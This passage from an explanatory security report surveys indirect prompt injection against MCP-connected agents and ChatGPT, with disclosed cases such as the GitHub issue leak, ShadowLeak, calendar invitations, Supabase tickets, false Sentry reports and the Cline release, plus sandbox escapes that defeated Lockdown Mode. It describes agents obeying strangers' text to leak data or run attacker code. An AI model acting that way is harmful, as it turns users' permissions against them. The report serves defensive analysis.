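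The confirmed figures are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues classified 54 servers as communication and email, yet confirmed only three of them as bringing in outside text, even though inboxes routinely receive it. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the team could not easily obtain, and others would not run reliably. A tool that failed the live test may therefore be harmless, or it may not have worked. Judged by their descriptions alone, 46% of the tools would count as risky.

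This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues confirmed that 4% of tools bring in outside text, while Zhang and colleagues confirmed 54%. Zhang's team chose popular servers that all handle outside data, ran them with working accounts where they could, and counted small fields such as titles and profile texts. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share among tools that people actually use.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the chains work by building ten from popular servers and trying each ten times in Cursor, with approval prompts switched off. Nine chains leaked the planted private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain worked eight times out of ten. Another chain, which used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server, worked three times. In that chain, a hostile email led the model to forward older messages. The chain that never worked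 combined tools with little in common, including one for naming folders in a music collection.

The results depended more on the model than on the application. The team tried one chain on seven models in up to five applications, with three styles of instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. The attack succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 on DeepSeek-R1. All of these are 2025 models, and the user's request sent them directly to the hostile page. The tests show that ordinary servers can be combined in this way, but they give little evidence of how often current models would comply.

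### Applications that ask before a tool runs

Those tests ran without approval prompts, so it matters how many applications use such prompts. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined the code of 1,723 open-source host applications. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, discarded projects with fewer than ten stars, and used GPT-5 to separate hosts from servers, developer kits and documentation. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then read selected files from each project and recorded which controls the project had. On 50 projects that people had already labelled, the smaller model's answers were 98.3% accurate, excluding answers of "unsure".

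| Control | Share of applications |
| --- | --- |
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Stops and asks before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither an enable/disable control nor an approval step | 20.0% |

So in 62.8% of the applications, any enabled tool runs whenever the model requests it. Letting users disable tools does little to protect them against a hostile email, because they have to enable the mail tools to use them.

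The 37.2% may overstate how many people see a prompt, because Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code, and some applications let the user approve a tool permanently. According to Anthropic figures cited by Zhao and colleagues, about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones approve everything automatically. These figures don't measure whether people make good decisions when they do see a prompt.

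The survey is good evidence of what open-source developers build, but weaker evidence of what protects a typical user. Its sample leaves out commercial products such as Claude Desktop and ChatGPT, which have far more users than most projects on GitHub, and gives a project with ten stars the same weight as one with thousands. Nearly a third of the sample is developer tools and software that manages other servers, where an approval prompt may make less sense.

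Missing prompts matter more as tools become more powerful. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked 177,000 public MCP tools from November 2024 to February 2026, using downloads as a rough measure of use. Majeed and colleagues report that the share of use going to tools that directly change something outside the conversation rose from 27% to 65%.

### Software flaws and injection

Security teams usually learn about software flaws from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a numbered public list. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched it for flaws in MCP software disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. The search returned 119 records, some for unrelated products because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and other fields. After removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete entries,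 they had 24.

Sixteen of the 24 vulnerabilities are command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. In command injection, a program passes input to the operating system in a way that lets the input run as a command. Path traversal lets someone reach files outside the permitted folder, and remote code execution lets an outsider run their own program on the machine. The rest include hard-coded passwords and missing access checks. These are common mistakes with well-known fixes. Twenty-one of the 24 are rated high or critical.

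None of the 24 records is classified as indirect prompt injection, which He and colleagues treat as a distinct kind of attack. A CVE record normally lists a product, the affected versions and a fix. When a mail server correctly returns a hostile message and the model obeys it, there may be no faulty code to identify and no version that fixes the problem. The search would also miss an injection flaw recorded under an assistant's name with no mention of MCP. A low number of injection records therefore doesn't show that injection is rare.

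The two kinds of weakness can combine. Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git passed some tool inputs to Git without checking them properly. He et al. point out that an attacker could use prompt injection to supply such an input and run commands on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2025.12.17. Prompt injection can still mislead a model that uses the server, but it can no longer run commands through this flaw.

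Scans of source code can also miss hostile content that a server relays, such as a malicious email. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) summarises an earlier survey of 1,899 open-source servers, in which a general-purpose scanner found flaws in 7.2% of the 583 it analysed. A scanner made for MCP found tool poisoning in 5.5% of a random sample of 83. That is four or five servers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

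### Opportunity and harm

Surveys can show that opportunities for injection are common. Popular servers pass strangers' text to the model, mostly unfiltered, and other servers can read private data or send it out. Many open-source hosts will run all of these servers without asking the user.

These shares can't be multiplied into an overall risk because they come from different samples, and nobody has published which servers people connect to which hosts. The surveys also don't weight software by how much it is used. One server in the chains that Zhao and colleagues tested had 23.4 million downloads and another had 4,600, yet each counts once in their census. Weighting by use could raise or lower the percentages.

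These surveys do not measure harm, because none of the teams searched real mailboxes for hostile instructions or counted stolen data. Nine in ten of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined keep logs, which may contain some of this evidence, but the logs belong to the people and companies who run the software.

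## Disclosed cases of emails, issues and records read through tools

Since 2025, security researchers have published reports of named products in which an agent read a stranger's text and acted on it. One well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen in a real product, but even a large collection of cases can't establish how often it does. Most of the researchers attacked accounts they had set up themselves, so a successful demonstration usually has no victim.

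### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how such an issue could expose the same owner's private repositories.

The researchers created an account with a public repository for a small game and several private ones containing personal information. They filed an issue in the public repository with instructions for an AI agent. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server and asked it to look at the game's open issues. The agent fetched the issues, read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Anyone could read the pull request because the game's repository was public.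 It revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The agent stayed within its permissions. The owner had given it access to the private repositories and might well ask it to read one or open a pull request. The person who filed the issue needed no access to anything private. Invariant Labs therefore found no flaw in the server's code and said GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing the server. It still called the case a "critical vulnerability" affecting GitHub's server, in a post that also promotes its own security products.

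Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so this theft succeeds only if the user approves the calls or has turned off the prompts. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow".

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) updated its MCP server to scan the inputs of tool calls on public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, and block calls that contain them. Salaries don't count as secrets here, and GitHub warned that the feature would not stop leaks of other data. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them, though this would not remove instructions written in visible text.

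The December update also introduced an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds from the agent any text in public repositories written by people who do not have permission to change the code. This would block an outsider's hostile issue, but it also blocks outsiders' genuine bug reports, which are a large part of why projects have public issues. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* had called an earlier proposal of this kind "interesting but crude" because it would filter out useful contributions. The filter would also miss a hostile passage that a trusted colleague had pasted into their own issue.

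Lockdown mode then turned out to have a bug. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, a server shared by several people used the first person's credentials for everyone's lockdown checks. This was an ordinary programming mistake, and version 1.1.2 fixed it.

### Emails and calendar invitations in ChatGPT

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. In the demonstration, the user has connected Gmail, allowed web browsing and asked for research on the day's emails, one of which comes from the attacker. The agent takes an employee's name and address from another message and sends them to a website the attacker controls.

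Radware calls this a "zero-click" attack because the user does not have to open the email or approve anything, although they do have to ask for the research. The user sees no sign of the leak on the screen. The data leaves from OpenAI's servers, so an employer cannot detect the leak by monitoring its own network.

Radware also published its failed attempts. The agent recognised a direct instruction as malicious and refused a disguised version too. Later versions worked some of the time, and the final one worked in every repeated test, though Radware does not say how many tests it ran. The researchers had refined that message against one system, so its 100% success rate is not comparable with AgentDojo's rates for fixed attacks. The refusals suggest that OpenAI's training and restrictions made the agent harder to attack, but those defences did not stop researchers who kept revising the message.

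Radware reported the problem to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The disclosure does not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed the model, the browsing tool or both. Radware later found another attack, ZombieAgent, which exploited ChatGPT's memory and connections to other services. OpenAI patched it in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

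ShadowLeak used ChatGPT's Gmail connector, and Radware does not mention MCP. In September 2025, Eito Miyamura, founder of the security company EdisonWatch, examined the MCP support that OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT and demonstrated an attack involving it. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* describes the attack. The attacker sends the user a calendar invitation containing instructions. When the user later asks ChatGPT to check the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invitation, searches the user's mailbox for sensitive information and emails it to the attacker. The attacker needs only the user's email address, and the user does not have to accept the invitation.

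Unlike ShadowLeak, this attack required the user to approve ChatGPT's actions, and the MCP feature was available only in a developer mode at the time. Miyamura expected that ordinary people would keep clicking "approve" without knowing what they were approving. That is plausible, but the demonstration could not test it because the person clicking "approve" knew about the attack. EdisonWatch did not report the attack to OpenAI because it considered the weakness already known and not specific to ChatGPT, so there is no timeline of report and repair like Radware's.

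Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* (2025) places more emphasis on OpenAI's built-in Google connectors, which ChatGPT could use automatically once the user had authorised them. Users could turn off automatic use. They could also set Google Calendar to show only invitations that came from known senders or that they had accepted, which keeps strangers' text out of the calendar before a model reads it. It is harder to keep strangers' text out of a mailbox, because many people need to receive mail from strangers.

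### Support tickets in a database

A company's own database can contain hostile text if its customers can write to it. Supabase provides databases to software developers and publishes an MCP server for working with them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a demonstration by a team called General Analysis. In the demonstration, a developer asks the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an instruction written by a customer. The agent follows the instruction, collects private data from elsewhere in the database and writes the data into the ticket. The customer can read the ticket, so the attack needs no outgoing email or web request.

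Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that set which rows each user may see. In the demonstration, Cursor connected through the `service_role` role, which bypasses those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses row-level security and says that the database still enforces it fully, but acknowledges that the server had operated with higher privileges in this case. These accounts are compatible because the database correctly applied its rules, which exempt that role. The customer who wrote the ticket was not exempt, but benefited from the agent's exemption.

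Supabase accepted that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but said there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way. Its server already let developers make the connection read-only, restrict it to one project or choose which groups of tools the model could use. The server also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them. Supabase had tested these warnings on weaker models, which it expected to be easier to fool, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It concluded that its guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

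A read-only connection would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket, but Supabase considered prompt injection the main concern even in that mode. An agent that cannot write to the database may still have another tool that can send out what it reads.

Supabase advised most firmly against connecting an agent to production data, the live records of real customers. Injection would still be possible, but the attacker would find nothing valuable to steal. The company admitted that many people who build software with AI work alone and have no separate test database. The advice is also little help to a support worker who wants an assistant to answer real tickets.

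### False error reports

A case from June 2026 involved false error reports sent to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Applications submit these reports using a credential that is often public, so an outsider who finds it can submit a false one. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes agents that read such reports through Sentry's MCP server and acted on them. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, when a developer asked an agent to fix the supposed error, the agent ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. Sentry's server only retrieved the report, and the agent could run the code because it had its own access to the command line.

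Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations exposed to this attack and saw more than 100 agents act on false reports in controlled testing. The figure of 2,388 counts opportunities for attack, as the surveys' figures do. Tenet also reported confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, which suggests that its tests reached agents outside its laboratory. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration on a researcher's own account, but it is not evidence of criminal use.

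Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, reports a success rate of 85%. According to Tenet, whose account Callahan relays, the vendor, Sentry, acknowledged the problem and added a content filter but did not fix the underlying cause.

### The unauthorised release of Cline

The best-documented case of 2026 affected real users of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool whose developers keep its code on GitHub. In December 2025 the developers set up an agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues filed there. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this arrangement to giving every GitHub user access to the command line.

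The agent did not have permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with a nightly job that published new versions of the product. Someone who took control of the agent could use that storage to tamper with the job and steal its publishing credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times over the next five weeks (adnanthekhan, *Clinejection*, 2026). After getting no meaningful answer, Khan disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong credential for npm, the public registry from which developers install Cline's command-line program, and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan they held working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that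 it had revoked them all.

On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It matched the previous release except for its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program which users had not asked for. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Its investigation found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data. The release affected only people who installed the command-line program during those eight hours, whereas Khan had warned that an attacker could reach millions of developers through Cline's extension for code editors.

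The unauthorised release is certain, and the evidence that prompt injection led to it is strong but indirect. Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every attempt, and stressed in an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database that there had been no overt testing on the real one. Someone else does seem to have tested there. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists public records of an account, with a name resembling GitHub's own, that opened and closed test issues at Cline on 31 January. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. Cline itself traced the exposed credential to the same weakness.

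Neither Khan nor Cline says that MCP was involved. Cline's software inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so the hostile text did not need to arrive as a tool result. The case is still relevant to MCP hosts because an agent that fetched the same title through a tool and had the same command-line access would face the same problem.

Cline's fixes focused on limiting what a misled agent could reach, and none of them relies on a model recognising a malicious issue. Cline removed the issue-sorting agent and decided that any future automation would be read-only, with no access to the command line. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the shared storage, and Cline no longer keeps long-lived credentials for npm. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one no longer works.

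### Honest servers and valid permissions

None of the six cases needed a malicious server or a poisoned tool description.

| Case | Who could write the text | What delivered it to the agent | Authority the agent had | Outcome | MCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | GitHub's server | The owner's access to private repositories | Private details in a public pull request | Yes |
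| ShadowLeak | Anyone who knew the email address | ChatGPT's Gmail connector | Reading the mailbox and opening web pages | Personal details sent to a website | Not mentioned |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who knew the email address | ChatGPT's calendar connection | Searching and sending email, with approval | Emails sent to the attacker | Yes, according to SecurityWeek |
| Supabase ticket | A customer filing a ticket | Supabase's server | A role exempt from row-level security | Private records copied into the ticket | Yes |
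| Sentry error report | Anyone with the application's public credential | Sentry's server | The developer's command line | The attacker's code run on the developer's machine | Yes |
| Cline issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Cline's automated job | A command line beside the release system | Probable theft of credentials, then an unauthorised release | Not mentioned |

In most of these cases, a security team that checked each part separately would have found little wrong. The server returned the records the agent requested, and the user or developer had granted the permissions on purpose. Cline is a partial exception, because shared storage let an intruder reach credentials that the agent was never supposed to have. In the other cases, the agent caused harm by using legitimate permissions for a stranger's purpose. This is the confused deputy problem that David C described for the National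 Cyber Security Centre. Checking who is logged in does not help much, because the agent acts under the account of the person it is harming.

The cases differ in who could fix them. Willison observed in 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the similar flaws researchers had found in their products, usually by closing the route data could leave by. ShadowLeak fits this pattern at least in how quickly it was fixed. OpenAI ran the agent, the Gmail connector and the browsing tool, and could change any of them.

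Responsibility is more divided when users assemble the tools themselves. In the Supabase case, one company made the server, another made the code editor, and the developer chose the privileges. Each company's part worked as designed. Sentry could filter its error reports, but it could not control whether a developer's agent could also run commands. People who mix tools from different sources usually know the least about how to avoid the dangerous combination, but Willison concluded that vendors cannot protect them and that they have to avoid it themselves.

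### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm

Later accounts of demonstrations tend to present them as real attacks. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, illustrates the danger with two "real-world incidents". In one, attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories in early 2025, and a developer's assistant then leaked data from private ones. This appears to be the Invariant Labs case, in which researchers filed an issue on their own repository and extracted information they had planted. The OECD's summary of ZombieAgent, which is labelled as AI-generated, states that data theft had already occurred but names no victim. Neither account is good evidence that an attacker stole data.

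Attackers do send emails containing prompt injections to real people, but most of these injections seem to have been aimed at AI security tools. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime Security, which sells email protection and so sees a great deal of hostile mail. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026), they wrote that almost all the injections they were seeing in real emails tried to make these tools classify a message as harmless. Such an injection helps an ordinary phishing email reach a person, but doesn't try to use the recipient's assistant to steal data.

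By October, Sublime Security was reporting an invoice fraud campaign with injections aimed at email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes messages, sent mostly to financial controllers, that contained false invoices for around $88,000 and hidden instructions for any agent that summarised or acted on the mail. Unlike most of the demonstrations, this was an attempt against real companies, but the account does not establish that any agent obeyed or that anyone paid. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) had reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents, so more attempts are likely.

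Of the six cases in the table, only Cline's combines an unauthorised actor with confirmed effects on users. It is also the only one for which nobody has published direct proof of the injection. The demonstrations by Invariant Labs and Radware document the injection in detail but had no victims. None of these disclosures fully documents a theft from a real user's mailbox, from the hostile message to the stolen data.

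### How cases become public

Published cases cannot show how often these attacks succeed, because researchers choose which products to attack and which results to publish. An alarming result against a well-known product attracts more attention than an agent that refuses. Invariant Labs, Radware and EdisonWatch also offer tools against the problem they described, which gives them a reason to look for weaknesses and emphasise the ones they find. The demonstrations can still be sound, and vendors' replies often support them. OpenAI acknowledged ShadowLeak, and Supabase largely accepted the criticism of its server.

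The products also change. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak before Radware made it public, and the GitHub demonstration used a model from the spring of 2025. The experiments described earlier suggest that the best current models would resist many of these messages as published, but they do not show that new messages sent by the same routes would fail. Claude Opus 4.5 is newer than the model in the GitHub demonstration, and it still followed Khan's instruction every time, although the tools and the task were different.

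Successful thefts may never become public. The user in Radware's demonstration would have seen an ordinary research report, and the database queries in the Supabase demonstration came from an authorised role. Supabase's statement that no customer had reported a leak is useful, but it doesn't rule out leaks that customers failed to notice.

Cline learned that an exposed credential was still active when somebody used it to publish a release under Cline's name. Six days earlier, the company had finished an audit and correctly reported no unauthorised releases, but the credential still worked. An intruder who only wanted to read private data would have had no reason to publish anything.

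## Disclosed flaws in content rendered inside the chat

In the cases so far, an agent read a stranger's text and acted on it. In October and November 2026, two security companies disclosed flaws of a different kind in ChatGPT, which let code escape the panel meant to confine it. OpenAI has fixed both. Neither panel was an MCP Apps widget, but ChatGPT confines such widgets in much the same way.

The panel is an HTML preview, in which ChatGPT can turn a block of HTML from the conversation into a small working page inside the chat. That page can contain any code, so ChatGPT runs it in a sandboxed iframe on a separate web address, where it cannot read the main ChatGPT page. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, stresses that the sandbox has to be tight because untrusted code running outside it could use OpenAI's services and reach private data.

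### Persuading a model and escaping a container

An injected instruction works only if a model acts on it, usually through a channel that the host permits, and the same message may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A sandbox escape succeeds when code does something that the browser or application should have blocked, and it doesn't require a model to act. The code usually works every time until a developer fixes the flaw.

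He and colleagues trace both kinds of weakness to data that passes through tools without enough validation. That is fair, but the validation available for each is very different. A program can determine which web address a message came from, but no check can determine for certain whether a sentence in an email is an instruction the user wants followed.

"Sandbox escape" has two meanings in writing about MCP. Shen and colleagues use it for servers that run commands written by a model, where a command may break out of its container and reach the whole machine. In a chat window, it means that content in a panel breaks out into the surrounding page, which puts the user's account at risk.

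### A shared conversation that used its visitor's account

The research team at the security firm Parameter found a way to run code in the account of any logged-in user who opened a shared ChatGPT conversation. As *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes, the attacker publishes a conversation with ChatGPT's normal sharing feature and sends someone the link. When that person opens it, the attacker's code runs as part of ChatGPT's own website.

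In the team's tests, the code listed the visitor's conversations, opened a private one, and sent part of it to the researchers' server. In the most reliable version, the visitor had to click the Preview button once. In a later version the preview opened by itself, and the team reproduced this three times in a separate account. The code did not break out of the preview's frame, but the main ChatGPT page accepted a message from the preview without checking who had sent it.

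Goyal writes that the team could essentially perform any action on the visitor's account. This is a reasonable inference from the access the code had, though the tests he reports mostly involve reading conversations and sending data out. Reading conversations is serious in itself, because if the user in the email example had asked ChatGPT to summarise the unread messages, the attacker's code could have read the summary in the conversation history.

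ChatGPT had written the page earlier, in the attacker's own conversation, and the code called ChatGPT's services directly. The visitor's model was not involved, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have protected the visitor.

Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). OpenAI reproduced it, raised its severity from P2 to P1, the most serious category, and fixed it by 26 October. It paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought was a bit cheap. The researchers tested whether one account could steal another's private chats, but not on real users, and reported no criminal use of the flaw.

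### The purpose of Lockdown Mode

The second flaw mattered mainly because it defeated Lockdown Mode, a setting OpenAI had built to prevent data theft. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June, which some news reports give as its launch date. The setting is optional, and OpenAI originally aimed it at a small group of people with unusual security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

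Lockdown Mode does not try to stop injected text from reaching the model. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, describes its target as the final stage of an attack, when data leaves. The mode therefore restricts the features that could carry data out:

- web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network;
- Deep Research and agent mode are off;
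- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies, and cannot fetch them from the web;
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis;
- users cannot let code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code, use the network.

Radware's ShadowLeak attack depended on Deep Research and live browsing, so Lockdown Mode, as now described, would have blocked it. A hostile email could still distort a summary. The help page describes the same risk for instructions hidden in an uploaded file.

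Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the design. He considered the outward channel by far the easiest of the lethal trifecta's three capabilities to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. He also liked that the limits are deterministic, meaning ordinary software enforces them and no AI system has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. But he pointed out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

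Connected apps are the obvious gap in the mode's protections. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with those protections. In managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app or MCP connection, and administrators have to choose which to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable a write action, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see its effects. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent used a trusted server to leak data in a public pull request.

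OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leave, and it names newly discovered techniques among the remaining risks. Its list of restricted features does not include HTML previews. The closest item covers Canvas, and Willison believes HTML previews are the latest version of that feature.

### Data sent out despite Lockdown Mode

Researchers at the security company Check Point found that an HTML preview in ChatGPT could send chat data to an outside server even with Lockdown Mode on. The preview could open a new window where the sandbox's restrictions no longer applied. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported the disclosure on 5 November, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September.

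According to the Danish report *ChatGPTs ekstra sikkerhed er usikker* (Allan, 2026), Check Point's test used a custom chatbot with malicious instructions, and the user did not have to click a link or approve the transfer. Check Point singled out ChatGPT's desktop application as open to theft without a click, though the underlying weakness was not limited to that application.

Press coverage is somewhat inconsistent about what an attacker could take. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* refers to an entire chat history, while Check Point's quoted statements cover the narrower case of data leaving a conversation. Only Parameter's flaw clearly exposed a user's other chats.

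The attacker also controlled the new window's title and contents, and could give it ChatGPT's icon. Check Point warned that a false update notice there could persuade someone to install malware. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a similar campaign, disclosed in May 2026, in which attackers put a fake service notice on a shared page at ChatGPT's real address and sent people to their own download sites. The attackers misused a permitted feature without breaking any sandbox. Unlike the two flaws, this misuse was observed in actual attacks.

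Check Point told The Hacker News that the flaws it and Parameter had reported were different vulnerabilities in the same component. OpenAI had fixed Check Point's a month before Parameter reported the other, so the first fix evidently left the second vulnerability open. This is normal for software, but it means that a patched panel may still be vulnerable.

### When an instruction produces the page

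An attacker can also combine injection with a sandbox escape. Suppose the stranger's email causes the assistant to answer with a small web page that includes details from the other messages. The host tries to stop the page from sending data out, but a sandbox flaw like the one Check Point found can let the page send those details to the stranger.

If the model follows the email's instructions with probability *p*, and the page then gets the data out with probability *q*, the attack succeeds with probability *pq*. Training can lower *p* but has not brought it to zero. A software flaw tends to make *q* close to 1 while it is open and 0 after it is fixed. An email whose instructions the model follows 1% of the time would therefore steal data by that route about 1% of the time before the fix and never afterwards. Lockdown Mode leaves *p* unchanged, so someone who turns it on is relying almost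 entirely on a low *q*.

The published accounts provide stronger evidence for each half separately than for the two together. Check Point said an attack could start from a malicious prompt, a malicious custom chatbot or a shared chat, but did not list a message fetched by a tool. A model is supposed to give considerable authority to instructions from a custom chatbot's developer, so its obedience in Check Point's test is weak evidence of how it would treat a stranger's email.

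Two earlier findings by the same company show how instructions could exploit weak containers elsewhere in ChatGPT. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported in March that the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had an unintended path to the internet. A single malicious prompt could leak the user's messages and uploaded files through it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that in September the company showed that different accounts' containers shared an internal service. An instruction sent through that service could make one user's agent pass sensitive data to another account. OpenAI closed that path too.

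| Case | Did a model have to follow hostile text? | Did a container fail? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub issue (2025) | Yes | No | Private details in a public pull request |
| Parameter's shared conversation | No | Yes | Private chats read through the visitor's account |
| Check Point's preview, custom chatbot test | Yes, from the chatbot's developer | Yes | Chat data sent out despite Lockdown Mode |
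| Check Point's finding of March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Messages and files open to theft |
| Fake notices on shared pages | No | No | People sent to malicious downloads |

### How far the findings apply to MCP Apps

MCP Apps hosts, like HTML previews, rely on frames to isolate untrusted pages and on messages between the frames and the host. According to a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a host cannot put a server's HTML directly into its own page because the HTML would inherit the wrong environment.

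Parameter's flaw is closely related to MCP. Before the team found the version with a shared conversation, it had a working attack whose sender was a ChatGPT App under its own control, and such apps are built on MCP. Goyal considered this first version unconvincing as a real attack because the victim would have had to connect or invoke the app. It is still evidence that an app could cross the boundary in a major MCP host. Goyal does not specify whether the app used the MCP Apps standard or ChatGPT's own functions.

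The fault was in a component of ChatGPT's page, so a host without that component would not have had the same flaw, but it could have a similar one. The MCP Apps specification governs the messages that a widget and its host are supposed to exchange. A host that follows it exactly may still have other software on its page that listens for messages, and a widget can try to reach that software. Kale argues that the July 2026 revision of MCP generally shifts security enforcement from the protocol to those who build and run the software.

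Each host sets the permissions that determine whether a widget can open a new window and whether that window keeps the widget's restrictions. A host that sets them incorrectly could have a leak similar to the one Check Point disclosed, but nobody has shown this in an MCP Apps host.

The combined attack is harder through MCP Apps because a hostile email cannot alter a template that the server's developer has already written. The email's sender would need a template that runs data as code, the weakness that Zavodchik and colleagues warned about.

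At least one real server had that weakness in its widget. GitLab's *GHSA-x975-rgx4-5fh4* (2026), an advisory from June, concerns `appium-mcp`, a server for testing mobile apps. Its widget displayed text from the app under test without encoding it, so whoever controlled that app could make a script run in the tester's MCP client. The script could then use the widget's ordinary message channel to ask the client to call tools, for example to take screenshots, without having to escape the widget. The widget used the older MCP-UI format, and the mistake was in the server's code. The advisory rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10, and version 1.85.10 fixes it.

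Two other flaws involve MCP software and displayed or generated interfaces, but neither is an escape from an MCP Apps widget:

- The security vendor PointGuard AI describes a flaw in 5ire, an MCP client that displayed hostile HTML without cleaning it. An attacker could use this to add a new MCP server and eventually run commands on the user's computer. Version 0.15.3 fixed it, and there were no public reports of attacks when the flaw became public.
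- Ferris (2026), in *Prefab UI sandbox escape fixed in 0.21.0*, covers an optional feature that generates interfaces for MCP servers. Code submitted to the feature could reach files on the server itself. The maximum severity score of 10.0 applies only where the operator has enabled the feature, installed a particular program and left the server without a login.

A limited search of security news and advisories in December 2026 found no confirmed escape from an MCP Apps host apart from Parameter's first version, and no report of criminals attacking one. This is weak evidence of safety, because the extension had been stable for less than a year and many of its hosts are commercial products whose code outsiders cannot inspect. HTML previews also had no publicly known flaw of this severity until late October, and then two came to light within nine days.

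## Tests of defences that train the model or screen its input

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, mark tool results as untrusted, or run a detector over the results before the model reads them. All three methods aim to stop the model from following instructions that a third party has put in tool results, but none of them changes what the agent is allowed to do. A useful test should measure both how many attacks a defence stops and how much legitimate work it disrupts. Many published tests report only the attacks.

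### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by how much the model should trust them. The sources include safety policies in system messages, guidance from a product's developer, requests from users and information from the web. During training, the model works through conversations in which sources conflict and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. Tool results rank below the user, so in the email example the model should report the stranger's extra sentence and not act on it. OpenAI released a dataset for this training, IH-Challenge, in March 2026. On its page about prompt injections, OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

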